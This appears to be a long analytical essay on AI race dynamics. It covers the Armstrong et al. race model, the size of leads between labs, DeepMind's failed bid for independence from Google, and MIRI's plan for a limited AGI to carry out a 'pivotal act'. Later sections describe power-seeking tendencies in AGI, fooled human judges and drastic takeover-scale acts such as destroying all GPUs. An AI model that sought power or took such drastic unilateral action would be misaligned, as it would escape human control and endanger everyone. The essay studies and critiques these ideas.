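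With a gap of 0.25 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The second team would get nothing from losing, so it would accept almost any risk to win. If e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. The second team now expects a payoff of 0.25 whether it accepts defeat or overtakes, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. If e is 0.25 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

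In this version of the model, the leader always wins, and all the danger comes from what it does to stay ahead. A project can therefore start out careful, come first and still cause the disaster, whereas in the first section's worked example the careful project either finished its safety work or lost the race.

The two are closely related, though, because ability and safety use the same units. Complete safety reduces ability by one unit, so the gap measures the fraction of that loss that the lead can offset. At e = 1, the leader is completely safe only if its lead offsets the whole loss, as in the timing argument. At e = 0.5, a lead half as large is enough.

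### More teams and more information

The formula above gives the risk for a particular gap. To find the average risk, the paper draws each team's ability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means ability matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equal in ability and take no precautions at all.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three situations. In the first, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own ability. In the third, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

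| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and the gap between the two best teams tends to be smaller. But when teams know only their own ability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. For example, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

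Safety improves when a leader knows it has room for extra precautions, but suffers when the other teams know they have fallen behind. The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's ability, including its own. When both μ and enmity are low, full information, where every team sees every team's ability, can be safer than private information, where each team sees only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% with full information and 78% with private information. The paper's formulas therefore do not quite support Bostrom's book, which describes each increase in information as making the race worse.

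According to the paper, AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own teams' ability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Belief in a competitor can also drive a race when there isn't one. According to Bostrom, the Allies probably built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly thought Germany was close to having one.

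The paper recommends reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge, an idea Bostrom developed into a broader case for collaboration. It also suggests steering research toward methods that give little reward for taking risks.

### Objections and later models

"Racing to the Precipice" lists some of its model's simplifications. Real teams might have only a rough idea of one another's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or not know how safe their own system is. They also adjust as they go, whereas the model considers only the equilibrium.

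In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader argued that an AI may have to be at least somewhat safe to be useful in the real world. If so, some safety work adds to a team's score, and the pressure to cut it is weaker than the model implies. The discussion also included the idea of adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. If a team instead keeps half of its maximum payoff when another team causes the disaster, the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.5 (with a gap of 0.25 and e = 1), because the second team has more to lose by causing the disaster itself. But equal harm is the natural assumption for the kind of catastrophe Bostrom had in mind.

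A more serious problem is that the model assumes every team understands the danger, which the careless rival in the early plans often did not. If the second team thinks its system is safe and takes no precautions, the leader has to keep its own safety below the gap Δ to win, regardless of the enmity between the teams. With a gap of 0.25, the risk is then at least 75%.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* has each team choose its safety level once, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because this was a game, it is better evidence of how people react to competition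 than of how a company with lawyers and a board would behave.

Repeated choices can also change the incentives. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that earn money from ordinary AI products in each round before anyone reaches the final prize. Unsafe teams move faster and take a larger share of the market, but others may find them out and stop using their products. A team that expects many more rounds therefore has more ordinary business to lose than one that expects to finish soon.

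*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The model has a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. In one equilibrium, both firms race all the time. In another, two firms with equal capabilities both pause while they are only a little above the threshold, but race if they get too far past it. A tie can therefore allow both firms to stop, whereas in the 2013 model two equal teams are the worst case, with a gap of zero and no safety at all. The pause is not guaranteed, because racing all the time remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

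Secrecy also looks worse in a race of this kind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Fudenberg and Koh with the finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep pacing themselves. A firm that cannot see what its rival has built cannot tell whether the rival has paused. The 2013 result that ignorance is safest therefore depends on teams making one choice and being unable to respond to one another. The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. The same paper cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

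### Openness and the size of the lead

In the race model, luck determines the size of a project's lead, but in practice a project can shrink its own lead by publishing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered whether AI developers should release their code and research. Most of the leading developers did so to a large extent at the time.

Bostrom thought that openness was mostly good for society in the short term, because it spreads useful software at almost no cost and probably speeds up research. He worried about the period when somebody is close to building advanced AI. If everyone has the same code and ideas, the leader is not far ahead and may lose the race after even a small delay. The winner may then be a project that skipped every safety method that would have slowed it down or limited its system's performance.

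Bostrom noted that the team that has an idea first keeps a short lead even if it publishes everything, because copying the idea takes time and researchers good enough to understand it. But a project that keeps its work secret to protect its lead may have trouble hiring the people who would put it ahead. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and Bostrom thought this mattered most to the best young ones.

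Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, and that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities was more dangerous. The race model, in which the leader's safety level is Δ/e, helps to explain the distinction. Publishing code narrows the gap Δ, while publishing goals that other people can live with may reduce e. If e = 1 and publishing code cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.25, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the project also convinces its rivals that they would share in its success, and e falls to 0.5, the risk returns to 50%.

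Secrecy also has drawbacks. A leading project that outsiders cannot inspect may not be careful at all, and Bostrom wanted outsiders to be able to help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also thought openness made it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race is likely to promote secrecy and so make it harder for the public to debate the risks. A leader that hides its work to protect its time for safety may have fewer people checking whether it uses that time well.

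### How long leads are now

Recent leads look short. According to Epoch AI, the most capable model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

If those figures are roughly right, they are near the bottom of Bostrom's table. Seven weeks falls between the one-month lag in human spaceflight and the four-month lags for satellites and missiles. Seven weeks is also about a fifteenth of the two years Yudkowsky thought alignment would add to a long project, and less than the three months OpenAI needed to repeat its alignment training on a much weaker model.

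The shortage looks even worse in the race model. If complete safety takes two years and the lead is seven weeks, the gap is about 0.07. The risk of disaster is then about 93% at e = 1 and 87% at e = 0.5. These numbers are not a forecast, since they assume that safety rises steadily with the time a team spends on it. But they show how far a seven-week lead is from the one the plan needed.

A seven-week lead would still be enough to produce a single winner if takeoff lasted a few days. The data are therefore stronger evidence against the leader having time to spend on safety than against there being one leader. This is bad because a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without having had time to align the system that provided it.

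Public models are an imperfect guide to the projects behind them. A company can replace its own best model, which counts as a change in the top model even though no rival has caught up. A company might also use a stronger model privately for months to speed up its own research, which would make its real lead longer than its public one. Its rivals may be holding models back too, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than it appears.

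Matching an existing model is also easier than building the next one. A follower can copy published methods or train its system on the leader's outputs, and may score nearly as well on the same tests without being able to make the next advance. A follower whose models lag by four months could therefore be much further behind in research ability. Published work can also fail to show who is ahead. The academics who published public-key cryptography in the 1970s were years behind the British government, which had kept its work secret.

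## DeepMind's attempt to be the one project, inside Google

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, DeepMind was probably the closest real counterpart to the leading project he described. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer, then took a PhD in neuroscience because he thought AGI researchers should borrow the brain's methods. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

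Hassabis first named DeepMind in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, his real aim in going was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel provided £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

### The secluded research centre

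Hassabis was outside the circle around the Singularity Institute, but he shared its view that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. The main account of his thinking is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography for which Hassabis gave more than thirty hours of interviews. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on a safe superintelligence. Mallaby traces the idea to the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who trains on a hidden space station for a war against aliens.

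The idea fits the timing argument well. If the best researchers all work in one place, the nearest rival has to manage without them and takes longer. If they work in seclusion, less of what they learn reaches that rival. The group could then use its lead to work on safety.

But the Manhattan Project had advantages that no company has. The American government paid for it, imposed wartime secrecy on it and controlled the scarce materials, though Soviet spies still got in. Hassabis could only offer people jobs, and his plan needed the world's best AI researchers, and the rich people who might fund them, to agree that the researchers should all work together at his company. Peter McCluskey concludes in his *Book review* of the biography, posted on LessWrong, that the plan "didn't survive contact with the egos that AI attracted".

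### What Google agreed to in 2014

DeepMind also needed far more money and computing power than its founders had. Accounts differ on how urgent the need was. Hodson wrote that the company had plenty of cash and could have paid for its research by designing games. In McCluskey's summary of the biography, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked having to spend time raising money.

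Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million to $650 million.

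DeepMind's founders wanted Google's resources without Google's control. Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers drew up in the year before the sale. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the agreement would put the core technology under an Ethics Board, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, though neither company had published its membership. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so Hodson's account of its terms relies on one person familiar with the deal.

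On that description, the contract gave DeepMind little protection until AGI was created. It covered AGI "whenever it may be created", but left Google in charge of the budget and computers that DeepMind needed to build it. The protection also depended on somebody deciding that a system counted as AGI. In August 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was close, which implies that it had not arrived. By his reckoning, the board's main power would still not have come into force, although Google had been selling powerful general-purpose models for years.

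### The SpaceX meeting and OpenAI

In August 2015, DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX. The guests included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The board was supposed to let people outside DeepMind and Google hear about the company's plans and judge whether they were safe. It could also have given powerful outsiders a stake in the leading project, and so less reason to start another one.

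A few months later, in December, Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI, a non-profit that promised to share its research. Hoffman and Thiel were among the first donors. Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him. In a passage that McCluskey quotes, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith and that they used what they learned there against Hassabis. Mallaby compares the launch to the Fall, with OpenAI as the serpent.

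The meeting failed because outsiders cannot supervise a project without learning about it, and people rich enough to be useful supporters can also fund a competitor. DeepMind got the worst of Bostrom's trade-off over openness, because it revealed its plans to potential rivals and the board still did not become an effective check.

Musk said he wanted a competitor because he was afraid of a big corporation controlling AI. He had also reacted badly when Larry Page, a Google founder, told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and Mallaby thinks he was still bitter about the rejection and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the most dangerous value.

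### The autonomy talks

Hassabis and Suleyman then spent years trying to get more independence from Google. They had an opening in 2015, when Google reorganized under a new parent company, Alphabet, whose other businesses were supposed to have more autonomy.

According to Mallaby, one proposal was a governing board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, either company would have needed two of the three independents to win a disagreement, so neither the founders nor Alphabet could have decided alone what happened to the technology. The board could also have acted long before anyone had built AGI, which would have fixed one of the weaknesses of the 2014 contract. But a board like this cannot easily force a parent company to keep paying for research it no longer controls, and Alphabet had little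 to gain by giving up its majority.

DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors so they could fund the research themselves. Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it, even though he had helped fund OpenAI. With that money, DeepMind's leaders could have threatened to leave Google, and perhaps done so.

The $5 billion was a large sum for the time. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or roughly $360 million, so it would have covered about fourteen years of losses at that rate. Today it would pay for only about ten training runs at the price Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. The founders would also have been starting again in some respects, because Google owned the company and much of its staff's pay was tied to the sale. Hodson reported that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout. McCluskey thinks OpenAI and Anthropic,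 which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, later showed that raising enough money independently was hard but possible.

In 2018, the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, for $15 billion over ten years. DeepMind would have had $1.5 billion a year to spend, about four times its 2017 loss, without having to ask for it annually. Of all the proposals, this one came closest to giving a careful project both independence and time. But Alphabet would have been paying for a laboratory that could refuse to hand over its most valuable results.

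In November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health, which showed how it might treat a part of DeepMind that it wanted. Suleyman had set up the division in 2016 to work with British hospitals, and had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had moved yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent, but some of the division's employees were angry and planned to leave.

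The founders were asking Google for a board with real authority, but the panel of independent reviewers they ran at DeepMind Health had very little. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode said he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair defended the panel by saying its members could speak freely.

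The founders did have some influence. Hodson thought Google would rather let Hassabis keep his researchers happy than see them go to Facebook or Apple, and DeepMind's successes were excellent publicity. Its program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, before an audience of 280 million. Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was also sympathetic to Hassabis, and once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

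These advantages did not last. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over Alphabet as well. McCluskey notes tension between Pichai and Hassabis from about 2017. In May 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders had argued to Google, which controlled their technology, that no single company should control technology this powerful.

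Google had business reasons to refuse DeepMind independence even if it cared about safety. It had paid at least $600 million for DeepMind and was covering losses of hundreds of millions a year. AI was becoming more important to its search engine and other products. The founders wanted the power to withhold discoveries, and an independent DeepMind might have withheld one that Google needed to keep up with a competitor.

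### Whether OpenAI ended the hope of a lead

In a 2017 document that MIRI published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky blamed Musk, judging that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed Hassabis's bid for a lead. Most of the document describes the standards an AGI project should meet, and Yudkowsky does not treat DeepMind as having met them.

His view has considerable merit. Hassabis's plan depended on gathering the best people, and OpenAI gave them somewhere else to go. It also offered a different kind of work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, loved that the company revered engineers. Hassabis and his colleagues, by contrast, looked down on its approach as brute force. OpenAI later overtook DeepMind in language models.

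DeepMind's judgement contributed to that. According to McCluskey, it underestimated scaling laws around 2019, the fairly predictable way models improve with more data and computing power, and fell behind for a while. A project with no serious rival could have recovered from this mistake, so the mistake does not really clear Musk of blame. It does show that DeepMind could stay ahead of other well-funded laboratories only if it was right about how to build AGI.

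Competitors were also forming before OpenAI existed. Facebook had been willing to outbid Google for DeepMind. Google already had another AI laboratory, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. For nine years after Google bought DeepMind, the two laboratories worked separately, so DeepMind was not the only major AI project even within Google.

McCluskey thinks the biggest setback to cooperation may have come in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then. OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Hassabis had warned against moving fast only a few weeks earlier. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who did not realize they were holding dangerous material, in an interview that Perrigo recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis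 on AI in the Military* (2025). Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT came out.

Google reacted by merging DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023, with Hassabis in charge. The merger gave him a larger team and finally brought most of Google's leading AI researchers into one organization, but Google did it to catch up, so he had much less time.

Mallaby doubts that a single effort was possible and leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. McCluskey isn't convinced, particularly by the idea that competition with China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies. He reads Mallaby's own evidence as suggesting that Musk and Altman started that race for reasons unrelated to China. He adds that countries far more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

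The nuclear comparison only partly supports Hassabis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that rivals can agree to limit a race, but he was hoping for more than that. Five countries had already tested nuclear weapons by the time the treaty was signed in 1968. It also relies on inspectors tracking uranium and plutonium, and nobody can track ideas about AI in the same way.

McCluskey is more convincing about the causes of this particular race. The failed takeover bid and the argument at a party were not inevitable, and without them OpenAI might have started later or not at all. But it is hard to see what would have kept everyone in one project for the next ten years. AI researchers could take their knowledge to a new employer at any time, and investors had good reason to help them. OpenAI itself could not keep some of its senior staff, who left to found Anthropic.

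Yudkowsky's explanation also leaves out Google. Even if Musk had never founded OpenAI and DeepMind had kept a lead of several years, Hassabis would have needed Google's permission to spend those years on safety, because Google had refused him the independence to decide for himself. The early plans assumed that the people who worried about AGI would control the leading project, but at DeepMind they ran the research while Google owned the company.

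### Hassabis after the talks

Hassabis later concluded that governance structures would not have secured safety anyway. He has a point, since a board can delay a launch but cannot align a system or slow down a competitor. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days. But the conclusion is convenient for someone who spent years asking for such a structure and did not get it, and nobody knows what an independent DeepMind with $15 billion would have done.

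Hassabis has also said that he would have preferred AGI to be developed at something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that mostly European governments fund jointly, with scientists working more slowly and understanding each step before taking the next. This keeps the collaboration and slow pace of his original idea but drops the secrecy and private ownership. It would need governments to agree, however, and Hassabis had been unable to get even one company to agree to something smaller.

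In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Kavukcuoglu would be a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive. This moved day-to-day control of the laboratory slightly closer to Google's management.

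Hassabis presented the change as a way to have more influence. He told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes him as telling them it was critical that "we collectively get the next steps right". A Google spokesperson said he would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

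Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* treated the reshuffle as evidence that the people building AI believe something extraordinary is close. The changes may also have had a more ordinary cause, since Google's next flagship model was late and investors worried that the company was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet did not say what prompted them. Hassabis handed over the development of Google's most powerful models when he believed AGI was near, which is when his involvement would have mattered most to the plan for a secluded centre.

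By then the researchers Hassabis had hoped to gather were spread across the industry. Suleyman was running AI at Microsoft. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for their work on AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI. On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in AI and other sciences.

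Dean said that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted the same freedom and spent years negotiating for it inside Google. Dean's team left instead, and Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply the computing power.

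## MIRI's plan for a limited AGI and a pivotal act

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating over who would control AGI once they had built it. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was more concerned with what a careful project should do with an AGI in the short time before its rivals had one too. By 2017, MIRI thought the project should use the system only to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe with AGI, and leave the bigger decisions about the future until afterwards.

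MIRI (2017) outlined the plan in a fundraising appeal that December. Its researchers worked backward from the outcome they wanted, asking at each step what was most likely to bring it about, until they reached something people could already work on. MIRI (2016) had described its more hopeful scenarios in chronological order, beginning with a research community that understood the problems in principle and had formal tools for tackling them.

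### The plan, from the end to the beginning

Each item on the 2017 list depends on the one after it.

1. A good long-run future. MIRI wanted humanity to work out what the best future would be, for all sentient beings, and then bring it about. It thought nobody could yet say much about what that future looked like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would make catastrophic mistakes.

2. A stable period for reflection. People would use this time to improve their judgement and to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI.

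3. An end to the acute risk period, which is the time during which some project could cause a global catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. While it lasts, people have to make permanent decisions in a hurry.

4. A technology that can end the acute risk period. MIRI thought several future technologies might do this, but did not name them.

5. A task-directed AGI that develops the technology. This is an AGI that carries out orders of limited scope. MIRI thought a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough.

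6. A minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

7. An adequate project that has a lead and understands its system. The lead has to be long enough for substantial safety work, and the project has to meet standards of secrecy, leadership and resources. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met them all.

8. Designs that people can align. Leading researchers have to steer the field early toward kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand.

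MIRI offered this route as the most likely explanation of a good outcome, if there was one. It gave no probabilities, and it thought less likely routes also deserved some of the world's effort. Because this route needs every item on the list, its chance of success is at most that of the least likely item.

Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own work programme. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that MIRI was researching the last item in the hope that whoever built an AGI would know which designs to choose. MIRI was not trying to build one itself, which would have been difficult on its 2017 budget of about $1.9 million.

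Bensinger also warned against misreading "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". Developers were supposed to over-engineer the system for safety and to give it as few capabilities as possible, because each extra capability must also be aligned and can also go wrong. The system still had to fail safely if it turned out much smarter than they intended. One reader asked whether a project could leave a known safety problem unsolved and keep the system too weak for the problem to appear. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this approach with its first AGI was probably in a really bad state.

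The most demanding technical condition was that developers understand their system while building it. MIRI wanted them to know which problems each part of the system was solving and how the parts interacted. It compared this to secure software, where experts can explain simply why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. The developers would have to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system was safe, and they could modify the system only in ways that kept it understandable.

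Instead, the leading AI systems are now very large neural networks, and researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside them. MIRI had expected that, for most approaches to AGI, aligning a finished design would take several extra years. In the timing argument, a project that picks such a design has already added years to its delay, D, by the time it starts any safety work.

### From a sovereign to a genie

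The Singularity Institute's original Sysop would have policed the solar system indefinitely, and an AI running Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) would have acted on humanity's idealized wishes. Bostrom calls systems like these "sovereigns" because they pursue long-term goals on their own. The 2017 plan called for a "genie", his term for a system that carries out one order and waits for the next.

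According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they mean, both before and during a job. The job also has an end, so the system doesn't need to become as powerful as possible. If the users ask for one pink car, it should paint one car pink and stop. And the developers have to describe only the job. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. The page describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

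MIRI postponed the larger ambition but did not give it up. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*, Bensinger wrote that if things went well, he expected humanity to build something vaguely like CEV eventually. He wanted to end the danger first, because people would then have plenty of time to work out what CEV is. Yudkowsky advised researchers to keep thinking about sovereigns in the meantime. He thought this was the best way to get a complete list of problems, which they could then check to see which ones a genie made easier.

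Outsiders found the change hard to follow. A commenter under *Two clarifications* complained that MIRI had never explained why it stopped trying to build a sovereign directly. MIRI's reasons are scattered across wiki pages and comment threads.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the limited job was easier. She gave the example of an AI told to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. The strawberry part is simple, but "undesirable" covers a great deal of what people care about, so developers would still have to describe human values. She thought there might instead be a fairly short mathematical definition of "the goals of a given agent", which an AI could use to work out what those goals are. Yudkowsky replied that this would be fine if humans had a known, well-defined set of goals. In practice, he argued, developers would have to train the system on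 human judgements about ordinary situations and hope that it drew the right conclusions about extraordinary ones, and the human judges could be fooled.

Kosoy's point about side effects is a good one, and it matters more for bigger tasks. An AI that has to stop every dangerous project on Earth can do far more accidental damage than one that has to move a strawberry.

Limiting the system's abilities is also hard. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that gaining more power and intelligence helps with almost any goal, so developers would have to work throughout the system to suppress the tendency to seek them. Developers also can't simply leave out an ability, because an AGI has no hand-built module for thinking about cars and another for planes. Yudkowsky liked to say that you cannot train a system to be very good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones.

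In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano raised the more practical objection that a genie that needs people to make every medium-term or long-term decision will soon be too slow to compete. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would tell it to do and then does it. His opponent thought it might be much easier to get an AI to make a burrito safely than to get it to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI-made burritos.

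Christiano's objection looks very strong for a system that has to run a business or an economy for years. It matters less for MIRI's genie, which only has to be competitive until it finishes one important job. MIRI's case for a limited AGI therefore depends on there being a job within a genie's limits that would end the danger.

### What counts as pivotal

MIRI called this job a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally also covered catastrophes on the same scale, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for positive events that secure a good outcome or drastically raise the chance of one.

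The page explains the idea with a deck of cards. Most cards stand for ordinary inventions, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Researchers keep dealing until they turn up an ace, which is a good outcome if it is red and a catastrophe if it is black. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because it would leave the game much the same.

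Curing cancer would not be a pivotal act. It would save millions of lives every year, but it would bring the alignment problem no closer to a solution, and another laboratory could still build an AGI that killed those same people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would not count either, nor would making a billion dollars on the stock market. Even a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be only a borderline case.

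The definition was deliberately strict because Yudkowsky's circle worried that people would stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. For example, a researcher applying for an AI safety grant might write about self-driving trucks, arguing that unemployed drivers slow the economy, a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race for AI. Each step is possible, but unemployed drivers are only one of thousands of small influences on whether countries race.

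The definition also excludes systems that are safe because they do very little. The page describes an AI so tightly confined that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it. This might be quite safe, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning that a particular theorem is provable. Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his model of a safe AGI, doesn't meet the definition for the same reason.

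Uploading researchers would count as a pivotal act. In Arbital's example, developers build a genie that is very good at engineering but does not model human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that can scan human brains and run them at high speed as accurately as possible. Then they upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

In one calendar year, the fifty would do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work. The speed matters more than the total, because Yudkowsky thought alignment required many steps that had to happen one after another. Each researcher would experience 10,000 years in that time, so a century of thinking would take less than four days. The two years of work that alignment might add to a project would take an hour and three quarters. Even if the nearest rival were three months behind, the researchers would experience 2,500 years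 in which to check their work.

These figures apply only to thinking. If the researchers needed to train a new AI on ordinary computers for a month, they would experience the wait as 833 years. They would also have to stay sane and on good terms for centuries in a community the size of a small village, and the developers would have to know that the scans were accurate. Arbital counted uploading as pivotal because it would let the researchers work faster than everyone else, but did not claim that it would save the world by itself, since they might still fail.

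People stretched the term anyway. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that those who had picked it up from context were using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply under the post suggests a sensible compromise, which is that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if somebody has a plan that will work as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI.

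### Why one project would have to act

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated alignment with Yudkowsky in a long online chat. The transcript (Ngo and Yudkowsky) contains one of the clearest explanations of why somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky thought that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few projects had AGI. Even if those few all agreed not to make their systems dangerously powerful, other projects would catch up, and eventually one of them would make its system intelligent enough to destroy the world. The leaders' restraint would only postpone the disaster, so one of them would have to use the time to stop the other projects.

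Yudkowsky also argued that the project would need a very capable AGI for this. If people could prevent the disaster without one, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he concluded that nothing an AI too weak to be dangerous could do would be enough. His example was an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might be nice to have but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the passage on weak AI and agrees that such an AI would not be enough.

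Yudkowsky's best-known example of a sufficient act was to "melt all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train and run AI. An AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy every such chip on Earth. He told Ngo that he did not plan to do this. Making the machines work safely in a complicated world full of people would take an enormous amount of alignment work, so it was a bad choice even by his own standards. He used the example to show roughly how powerful, and how politically unacceptable, an act had to be. He had a different act in mind, which he did not name, that he thought would be easier to align but just as unacceptable.

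This made the plan hard to assess. Readers could see that melting GPUs was a terrible idea, and Yudkowsky agreed, but they had no way to check whether the undisclosed act was any better.

Ngo suggested having the AGI speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. A project that could trust an AGI to do that could already carry out an easier pivotal act. Uploading researchers partly avoids the problem, since the AGI only has to build the equipment and humans do the research.

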